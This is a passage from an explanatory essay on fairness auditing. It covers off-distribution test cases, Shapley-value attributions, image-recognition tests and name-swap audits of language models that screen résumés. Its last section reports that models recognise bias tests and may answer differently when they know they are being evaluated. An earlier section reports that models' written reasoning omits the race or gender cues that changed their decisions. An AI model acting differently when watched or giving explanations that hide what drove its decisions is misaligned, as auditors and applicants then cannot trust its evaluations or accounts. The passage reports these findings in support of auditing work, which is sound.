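Populations also change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines changes in the share of people within a group who have a given outcome. Suppose a model approves 80 percent of applicants who would repay and 20 percent of those who wouldn't, whatever their group. If half of each group would repay, the approval rate is 50 percent for both. If that share falls to 30 percent in one group, its approval rate falls to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 percent, creating a 12-point gap even though the model hasn't changed.

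The paper proves that some measures of fairness stay the same after such a change. Each group's error rates, for people who would repay and for people who wouldn't, don't change. But this assumes that the new applicants otherwise resemble the old ones. If a lender starts serving a new kind of customer, the error rates can change too, and only constructed cases can test the model before those customers arrive.

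Some inputs that look unrealistic describe people who exist, like the many South Koreans whose combination of attributes was missing from the travel survey's sample. An auditor who tests only recorded combinations would miss these people.

### A model that discriminates only where nobody is

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) constructs a model for which both sides of this dispute are correct. Each applicant has a protected attribute a (0 or 1, equally common), another feature b (0 or 1), and a number c drawn at random between 0 and 1. When b = 0, the model ignores a and approves anyone whose c is above 0.5. When b = 1, it approves everyone with a = 1 and refuses everyone with a = 0.

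If b = 1 never occurs among real applicants, the model approves half of each group and the gap is zero. An auditor who doesn't know this might submit a sample in which 5 percent of the cases have b = 1:

| Cases | Share of the sample | Approved, a = 1 | Approved, a = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| b = 1 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| All | 100% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |

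The overall gap of 5 points applies only to the mix of cases in the auditor's sample. It would be 20 points if 20 percent of the cases had b = 1. The gap of 100 points among the cases with b = 1 doesn't depend on the mix, so it is more useful to report, along with the fact that no current applicant has b = 1. If b = 1 marked applications made through an app the lender plans to launch next year, the lender would have good reason to repair the model now.

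Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use the example to prove a theorem about the distance between two populations. They measure this by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the populations give to any set of cases. Here the distance is 5 percent, because b = 1 has a probability of 5 percent in the sample and zero among real applicants. The theorem states that for a distance α there are populations D and D′ and a model m with

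|μ_D(m) − μ_D′(m)| = α,

where μ is the group gap. The auditor's error can therefore grow linearly with the distance. The same holds for two measures that compare error rates, which the proof covers by assuming that every applicant deserves approval.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the error. A small group's rate is especially sensitive to a few badly chosen cases. Suppose women are 10 percent of a lender's applicants and the model approves every applicant. An auditor replaces half of the women with women of a kind that the model would refuse. This changes only 5 percent of the cases, so the distance is 5 percent, but the women's approval rate falls from 100 to 50 percent and the gap rises from 0 to 50 points.

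Large errors also occur when the inputs describe real people. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues considered a model trained on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its gap between men and women in California was 1 point. When they measured the gap on people from other states, the result was wrong by about 13 points on average. The gap exceeded 20 points in Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah, so an auditor using data from any of those states would have concluded that the model was unfair.

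They derive that limit from the four-fifths rule, but the rule concerns the ratio of two rates, not their difference. Rates of 40 and 30 percent differ by only 10 points but break the rule. Applying the actual rule might therefore change the number of misleading states, but the errors would remain. Every input in this experiment described a real person, so an auditor who wants to measure a gap needs cases that are both realistic and from the right population.

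They propose that the company label its own data with the model's decisions and give the auditor an artificial or deliberately blurred version that protects privacy. In their tests, this usually gave a more accurate estimate of the gap than querying the model with each feature drawn at random. Increasing the number of random queries didn't help much, because the estimate settled on the wrong value.

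But the auditor never queries the model under this scheme, so can't find out what it does when b = 1. The artificial data may also lose rules that involve several features. Two of the three versions explicitly preserve the relationships among the protected attribute, the true outcome and the decision, and within 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns, but this doesn't guarantee that a rule combining sex, age and working hours will survive. Probing is better suited to finding out how the model treats a particular kind of person, though the scheme suits an auditor who wants to measure a known population.

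### Two kinds of Shapley value

Researchers who explain individual decisions have a similar dispute. A common tool is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It takes the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output, and divides this difference among the person's features. A program reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders:

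φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)].

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over all orders, S is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only S is known.

To calculate v(S), the program needs values for the features it hasn't revealed yet. *Interventional* Shapley values take them from the whole population, whatever the known features are, which can combine an age of 19 with 40 years of work experience. *Observational* Shapley values take them from people who share the known features, so a 19-year-old gets the work experience of a 19-year-old. v(S) is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] for the interventional kind and E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] for the observational kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and asks researchers to report which one they used.

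Two small examples show how much the results can differ. In both, the features are standardised and the person has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. In the first, the model is f = x₁, so x₂ has no effect on it, but the two features have a correlation of 0.8. If the features are normally distributed, a person with x₂ = 1 has an expected x₁ of 0.8. The second example is the formula with the two income records, f = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

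| | f = x₁, interventional | f = x₁, observational | f = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂), interventional | f = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂), observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 0 | 0.8 | −5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.4 | −5 | 0.5 |

For example, the observational value of x₂ in the model f = x₁ is 0.4, the average of 0.8 − 0 (when the program reveals x₂ first) and 1 − 1 (when it reveals x₂ last).

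Suppose that x₁ is work experience and x₂ is age. Both values are correct. The interventional value is 0 because the model doesn't use age, and the observational value is 0.4 because older people tend to have more experience, which makes age informative about the score. An auditor would be wrong to take 0.4 as proof that the model uses the applicant's age, or 0 as proof that it favours no age group.

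The interventional values of 6 and −5 for the two income records describe the formula accurately, but they depend on what would happen if the records disagreed, which they never do. The observational values of 0.5 and 0.5 fit every applicant so far, but the lender would get no warning from them if it began to accept applications in which the stated income and the payslip differ.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they favor an explanation that is "true to the model". They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted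 risk fell much more with the interventional ranking.

That result was almost certain in advance, because the model was linear in the log-odds, which was the measure of risk. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average. This is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to the average. The experiment illustrates the argument well but adds little independent support.

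"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses a search for the genes that determine how leukaemia patients respond to a drug as its example of being "true to the data". In the simulation, the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the fitted model was of a kind that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had ignored. The interventional ranking improved with a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the results also depend on the choice of model.

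The experiment most relevant to auditors uses health records of 25,535 Americans. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value. They suggest using observational values to detect when a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute it doesn't receive, though they add that simpler methods such as correlation can also find proxies.

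*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features that matter equally. For any model in which one feature gets more credit, there is an equally accurate model in which the other gets more, even when credit is measured with observational values. An auditor should therefore be wary of a claim that a decision depended more on a postcode than on a closely related feature, since retraining the model might reverse the order.

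Choosing the explanation that people find easiest to understand doesn't help either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each unknown feature independently of the others. This version produces even more impossible combinations than ordinary interventional values do.

### A compromise that excludes unlikely inputs

Taufiq and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both kinds with a method called ManifoldShap. It sets features to chosen values, like the interventional kind, but counts only results that fall within a plausible region Z:

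v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

Suppose a program needs the model's expected score for a 70-year-old whose working hours it hasn't revealed. It takes the hours of four other people, 10, 20, 40 and 90, and the model's scores for a 70-year-old with these hours are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The interventional average is 0.55. If Z excludes a 70-year-old who works 90 hours, the average of the remaining three scores is 0.43, and the model's output for the excluded case no longer affects the result.

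They tested the method on an artificial problem in which the correct output is x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. One model always returned x₁. Another did the same inside a region with about 99.9 percent of the population but added 5x₂ outside it. For 500 people, the researchers counted how often each method gave more credit to x₂ than to x₁:

| Method | Model that always returns x₁ | Model that differs outside the region |
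|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| Observational | more than 30% | more than 10% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

ManifoldShap looks best overall, but only if behaviour outside the region shouldn't count. The interventional values are misleading about typical people, but they correctly reflect the altered model's use of x₂ outside the region.

The compromise also works less well when the features are more closely related. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and Z is a thin band around those cases, setting x₂ to 1 leaves only cases where x₁ is about 1. For the model f = x₁, x₂ then gets a credit of about 0.5 even though the model ignores it, which is the same error that observational values make. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy suffers when the plausible region is thin or sparse. Enlarging the region brings the values closer to the interventional ones, so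 they again depend on unlikely inputs.

The size of Z is critical in an audit of rare combinations because, as with outlier scores, a region that contains 99.9 percent of the population could still exclude every self-employed woman over 60.

### Both kinds in a test for equal treatment

The choice may matter less in some fairness tests. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that calculates Shapley values for many people and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values alone. If the inspector does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the decisions for the two groups. The test measures the inspector's performance by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

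The test can find differences between groups that don't appear in the predictions. For a model that predicts whether Californians commute for more than 20 minutes, an inspector given only the predictions had an AUC of 0.502 for telling Asian from Black residents. With the Shapley values, the AUC was 0.677. This doesn't mean that changing somebody's race would change the prediction. If a model gives education the same weight for everyone and one group has more education, the contributions of education differ between the groups, and the inspector can detect that difference. A matched pair that differs only in race would still get the same prediction.

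In a thesis, Ferrara compared the two kinds of Shapley value on four prediction tasks with US census data. On each task, the AUC was the same to about five decimal places. For income, it was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with observational ones. Ferrara calls the differences negligible.

The comparison was unlikely to find a difference, though, because it used linear models for both the predictions and the inspector. Both kinds of value are then linear functions of the same features, and a linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either. Each feature also had almost the same weight in the inspectors for income, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. That is surprising for features as closely related as age and marital status, so the software may have calculated nearly the same values twice. The comparison also covered only one pair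 of groups, White and "Other". It doesn't show that the choice is harmless for neural networks or decision trees, or for an auditor who wants to know which feature caused a difference.

### Photographs with an unusual number of cats

The best evidence that off-distribution inputs can reveal additional faults comes from tests on photographs. In *Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation*, Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues (2023) tested image recognition software from Google, Amazon and Microsoft with a tool called DistroFair. They compared types of object, such as cars and traffic lights, rather than groups of people. If the software misses traffic lights much more often than cars, for instance, a self-driving car that relies on it could be dangerous.

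DistroFair starts with a sample of photographs, here 615, mostly street scenes. It sorts them into similar groups and records the smallest and largest number of each object in a group, and the angles at which objects appear. It then adds, removes or rotates objects so that a picture falls outside these ranges. In one case, it added two cats to a street where the software had found none in the sample. Rajan and colleagues count a violation when the error rate for a type of object is above the average for all types, leaving out the type the tool edited.

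About 21 percent of the 56,544 edited pictures contributed to a violation. The original photographs revealed 79 violations and the edited ones revealed 103, with 52 in common. An auditor would have missed 51 of the 130 distinct violations (39 percent) by using only the originals, and 27 (21 percent) by using only the edited pictures.

The researchers also compared these pictures with edited ones that stayed within the recorded ranges. Going outside the ranges raised the share of pictures in which the software missed a previously recognised object, contributing to a violation, from 5.4 to 12.5 percent. Their claim that the method is up to 2.3 times as effective comes from this increase. For objects that the software reported only after the edit, the share rose less, from 14.9 to 16.9 percent.

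The definition of a violation is weak because some type of object will have an above-average error rate unless all the rates are identical, so the counts don't show that 130 differences were large enough to matter. They are better evidence that the pattern of errors changes when the scene is unusual.

It is also hard to separate the effect of an unusual scene from the effect of bad editing. Inserted objects can have the wrong lighting or hide other objects. In a survey with 81 valid responses, people rated the realism of original photographs at 7.89 out of 10, edited ones at 6.35, and those with inserted objects at 5.26. An automatic measure of realism gave the originals 0.695 and the edited pictures 0.696, so it did not detect the difference that people saw.

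Rajan and colleagues argue that editing didn't cause the errors, because the software was more accurate on pictures with inserted objects than on real photographs with the same number of objects. For Google's software on one set of street scenes, accuracy was 0.358 on the edited pictures and 0.132 on the real ones. But the editing tool puts inserted objects in plain view, while objects in real streets often block one another from view. This made the inserted objects easier to recognise, so the comparison can't rule out that the edits made other objects harder to recognise.

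Most of these scenes are unusual but possible. A street with two cats is outside the distribution only because the software found no cats in a small sample. The experiment therefore supports testing beyond the recorded cases, but provides little evidence about inputs that could never occur.

### Which conclusions each kind of input supports

A discriminatory pair proves that the system can respond to the sensitive attribute, even if the inputs are artificial. How much more it proves depends on how realistic the inputs are. Equal decisions on an artificial pair are only weak evidence that the system treats real people equally, because it may treat artificial inputs differently from real ones.

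| Input | What a discriminatory pair supports | What equal decisions support |
|---|---|---|
| Both profiles occur in the data | The model treats some current applicants differently. With prevalence, the auditor can estimate how many. | The model treats these profiles equally, though perhaps not similar ones. |
| A profile is missing from the data, but such people exist | The model would treat these people differently if they applied. The lender's own data can't show how many there are. | Some reassurance about these profiles, but less than for recorded ones. |
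| Nobody knows whether such people exist | The model responds to the attribute here. The auditor should look for a similar pair that is known to be realistic. | Very little |
| A profile is impossible | The model responds to the attribute for this input, perhaps by accident. The pair is only a lead. | Almost nothing about real people |

The two 130-year-olds show only that the model's decision depends on sex at an impossible age. But they led the auditor to a realistic case, a 64-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week, and the auditor can report that the lender would refuse her and approve an otherwise identical man.

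## Testing language models that screen job applicants

Some employers now use language models to screen job applicants. The model receives a prompt, which combines the employer's instructions, details of the job and a résumé, and it returns text, such as "yes", a score out of 100 or a short summary for a recruiter. The legal stakes are growing. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

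### What changes when the input is text

A résumé usually signals sex or race indirectly, through a name, a pronoun, a college or membership of a society, whereas a loan model may have a field for sex that the auditor can switch. Text also has no fixed set of fields, and applicants can describe the same job in countless ways. Auditors therefore write a template with slots for the name, school, previous jobs and so on. They can then choose combinations of slot values as they would for a loan model, including rare ones, such as a man of 60 who applies for an entry-level job in a nursery. The results may still depend on the template's wording.

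Answers can also vary from one run to the next. A language model chooses each word of its answer in turn, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias in the Tails* that the software running it can still introduce small differences, so they ran every prompt twice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made 20 calls per résumé at temperature 0 for the same reason.

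Suppose a model approves a borderline résumé half the time, whatever the name on it. Two identical copies will get different decisions in 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 percent of trials, so a single pair with different decisions does not show bias. The auditor has to compare approval rates, either over many pairs or over repeated runs of one pair. The auditor can generate as many runs as needed, and the sample-size formula used earlier for recorded applicants gives about 90 runs of each version to distinguish an approval rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent.

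### One audit from template to result

Gao and colleagues audited 14 language models by adapting the field experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US employers. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the jobs. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings in the United States, with a mix of firms similar to that in the field experiment.
2. Fill in the template. For each posting they generated four profiles, each with an age, a gender, a school, a degree, grades and previous jobs.
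3. Make the pairs. Each profile got a distinctively Black name in one version and a distinctively White name in the other, and nothing else differed. This gave 24,024 pairs.
4. Write the prompt. It told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. It gave the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by one profile.
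5. Submit every profile separately, with the same prompt for all models and a temperature of 0.
6. Count the pairs with different decisions, separately for each direction.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. The racial gap is (b − c)/24,024. McNemar's test then checks whether chance could explain the difference between b and c:

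χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186. Four pairs share each posting and may not be independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole postings as the unit. None of the main conclusions changed.

The table compares three of the models. The counts for the last two follow from the totals and gaps that Gao and colleagues report.

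| Model | Only White name approved | Only Black name approved | Pairs with different decisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points for White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 points for Black names |

Llama changed its decision in 15 percent of pairs, but four fifths of these changes cancelled each other out. Some changes may be reactions to particular names, and others may be random. The audit can't distinguish these causes, because Gao and colleagues treated answers at temperature 0 as fixed. But random changes should occur equally often in both directions, so they don't explain the gap.

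GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that favoured White names, and its gap was about the same as the 2.1 points that the field experiment found among human employers. Of the 13 models released from 2024 to 2026, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Results for gender were similar across the 13 models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

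Other research supports the direction of the newer models' results. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found an advantage for Black and female candidates but a penalty for disabled ones. It links these patterns to alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but their audit includes only one model from 2023. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including three versions of LLaMA 2. Across all of them, women were 14 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. At least some models from 2023 therefore already favoured women, which is evidence against a simple reversal on gender.

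### What a name signals besides race and sex

Changing only the name on a résumé may change more than the applicant's apparent race. Names also convey education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. "Mrs." indicates that a woman is married, and a first name can suggest an age because names go in and out of fashion. If an auditor uses only two or three names per group, the result may reflect those particular names rather than the group. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and gender, and no name appeared on more than 12 of their 2,484 résumés.

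The signal can also be too weak. Keita and colleagues combined names with other clues, such as affiliations and languages, and asked four models which group each of 504 completed résumés belonged to. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended in at least 98.5 percent of answers. They identified the Native American versions in 48 percent and the White versions in 8 percent, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the "Black" and "White" versions was therefore closer to comparing a stated race with an unstated one.

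An affiliation that signals race can also signal experience. An employer could count membership in a society for Black engineers as professional activity, so the White version should list a comparable society. Otherwise the pair will differ in experience as well as race.

### The prompt as part of the test case

A realistic test of a loan model needs realistic applicant features. When a language model screens résumés, its input also includes the employer's instructions and a description of the company, so these need to be realistic too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much this can matter.

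Karvonen and Marks started from two earlier tests in which a simple instruction against bias was enough to remove racial and gender gaps. One used 116 short scenarios written by a language model, and the other used real résumés, of which they kept 111 from information technology. Names signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

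Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic. They added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. The table shows the effect of using Meta's details.

| Models | Prompt | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Mistral Small 24B | Simple | About 2 points or less |
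| The same four | With Meta's details | Up to 11 points |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Meta's details, "yes" or "no" only | 6 to 9 points |
| The same three | With Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | As above, but only the top 10 percent | The gap returned |

Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some individual instructions against bias left gaps of up to 15 points. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. The last row uses the older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to be selective, so no difference could appear.

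It isn't clear why the added details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected phrases about diversity in Meta's description, but removing them left the gaps about the same. Employers also can't count on a better instruction against bias. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models in India, found that adding a fairness instruction reduced bias in most models but increased it in GLM 5.1.

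The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found similar omissions in most of the seven models it tested, although Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographic factors openly. Auditors therefore have to compare the models' decisions and can't rely on their explanations.

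These experiments simplify real hiring. The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, the real résumés came from one field, and newer models may show smaller gaps. But the results are strong evidence against approving a screening system on the basis of tests that use a bare prompt. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Bias in Language Models* for moving from "trick tests" to tests based on realistic use.

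### Correcting the model from the inside

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Concepts such as race often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. The correction has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and for gender, at every layer:

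1. Run the model on texts that differ in the attribute, and calculate the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the neutral midpoint between the groups, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

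If each activation had only two numbers, u might be (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint b might be 2. The activation v = (5, 5) has v · u = 7, which is 5 above the midpoint. The correction subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (2, 1), for which v · u is 2. The model then continues from the midpoint between the two groups, whichever group the applicant's name suggested.

The researchers derived the directions from the artificial scenarios and applied them to the real résumés. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Mistral's score on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7.

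The correction also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, using colleges that were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the correction, which was built from explicit signals of race, greatly reduced the difference. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, so deleting names is not enough to make a résumé anonymous.

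This method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT-4o over the internet can't apply it. The correction also covers only the attributes for which someone has found a direction, so it provides no assurance about age or disability.

### Salaries, scores and summaries

Hiring involves more than accepting or rejecting applicants, and a model can favour different groups in different outputs. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

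The versions differed in more than gender, however. One administrator appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Other male versions mentioned chairing a board committee, which could justify higher pay for anyone. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each name line with each set of descriptions. These are the salary differences when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter:

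| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior expert role, the name line had a significant effect only for Llama. The evidence that these models recommend higher pay for men because they are men is therefore weaker than the first result suggests.

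An auditor needs to repeat identical prompts to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of five suggested jobs as the number of titles they share, divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the average overlap was 0.527 between lists for men and women and 0.517 between two answers to the same prompt, so the men's and women's lists differed no more than repeated answers to one prompt.

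Nghiem and colleagues studied summaries that a second model or a recruiter might read instead of the résumé. They wrote 1,073 artificial résumés, gave each one names from eight combinations of race and gender, and had four models produce 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the assessments sometimes did. For one chief executive candidate, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when it had a Black man's.

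They then asked two models to score the candidates. If k of a candidate's eight versions reach the cut-off, the share of pairs of versions that receive different decisions is k(8 − k)/28. For example, if six versions reach the cut-off, the share is 12/28, or 43 percent. The table gives the average share for summaries written by Gemma and a cut-off of 6 out of 10.

| What the scoring model read | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by Gemma |
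|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| The assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |

The scoring models consistently gave some groups higher scores than others when they read the résumé. When they read only the assessment, these group differences nearly vanished, but individual decisions changed more often. An audit that measured only group gaps would have rated the assessment-only system as fairer.

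Much of this instability, which Nghiem and colleagues call a form of bias, may have little to do with names. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name had an unusually large effect on the assessment, rerunning the model with the same name did too. For GPT-4o-mini's summaries, changing the name made hardly more difference than repeating the run. Such arbitrary decisions can still be unfair to the applicant. An easy first check is to run each résumé twice under the same name and send the unstable cases to a person.

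Roy and colleagues tested whether asking a model for a score or a yes-or-no decision affects what an audit can detect. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding qualifications to a baseline résumé or removing them, then submitted the résumés to four models. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average score from one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, for all 14 jobs, but made the model shortlist candidates less often for only two. Because missing qualifications had so little effect on these yes-or-no decisions, an audit that relies on them is unlikely to detect a small effect of a candidate's name.

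The tests with names mostly found no significant differences in scores. Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes did not significantly change the scores. A parallel test with 400 first names from five racial and ethnic groups found 29 significant differences between groups, all for Nemotron.

The exceptions tended to appear with unusual profiles. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 points each for a complete résumé. When the résumé lacked two required qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. Roy and colleagues picked this example from many results after seeing them, so the difference may be due to chance. But an auditor could easily repeat the comparison, and a test that used only complete résumés would have missed the difference.

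### Why the results conflict

The same model can pass one audit and fail another. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by 0.37 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but by at least 6 points when Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta. Both audits tested the same model, so a difference between model generations can't explain this. Gao and colleagues also named the firm and its location, so those two facts alone probably don't produce the larger gap. Other possible causes include the description of the company's culture, the instruction against bias, which only Karvonen and Marks used, and the different résumés.

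Models seem to show smaller gaps when they reason before answering. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found effects of 3 to 5 percent, compared with 6 to 12 percent in Karvonen and Marks, and attributes the difference partly to reasoning. Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models they tested, so their results may not apply to an employer that leaves it on.

The gap in approval rates between groups depends partly on how selective the task is. If a model approves 98 percent of candidates overall, the gap between two groups of equal size can't exceed 4 percentage points, because the rates can be at most 100 and 96 percent. Suppose a Black-sounding name adds one point to a candidate's score. The gap then equals the share of candidates who are within one point below the cut-off. If that share is 1 percent at a lenient cut-off and 8 percent at a strict one, the same small preference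 produces a gap of 1 percentage point at the lenient cut-off and 8 at the strict one.

Whether a model appears to favor men or women can depend on which output is tested. Karvonen and Marks found that models preferred to interview women, while Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men. These results don't contradict each other, because Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in one study, where most models were more willing to hire women but offered them less pay.

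Some studies disagree because they measure different things. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o placed 76.6 percent of Asian, 68.5 percent of White and 65.9 percent of Black applicants above the cut-off. This is an in-distribution audit, like Bommasani and colleagues' audit of deployed hiring algorithms. The applicants' qualifications differed, so the gap doesn't contradict the results from matched pairs.

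DeepSeek R1 satisfied the four-fifths rule for gender and race separately, with lowest impact ratios of 0.85 and 0.81, but not for combinations of the two, where the lowest ratio was 0.62. Part of that drop is probably due to chance, as with the small groups of photographs that Aslam and colleagues ranked. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a vendor whose product scored best in the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

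### Whether models recognise a bias test

If a model can recognize a fairness test, it may answer more carefully than it would when screening real applicants. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use.

How the auditor presents the candidates strongly affects whether a model describes the prompt as a bias test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to describe the purpose of various prompts. The models called 89 percent of prompts fairness or bias tests when the prompts showed several profiles with an obvious demographic contrast, 2 percent when the contrast was disguised, and none when the prompt contained a single profile. But the figure was also 89 percent when the profiles differed only in an irrelevant attribute, so the models may be reacting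 to near-identical profiles and not to race or sex.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values distort their answers in a task involving donations. A note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all models, though the note may have worked partly as an instruction to behave well. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites more reassuring results, including a comparison in which only five of 25 models changed their behaviour by more than 1 percent.

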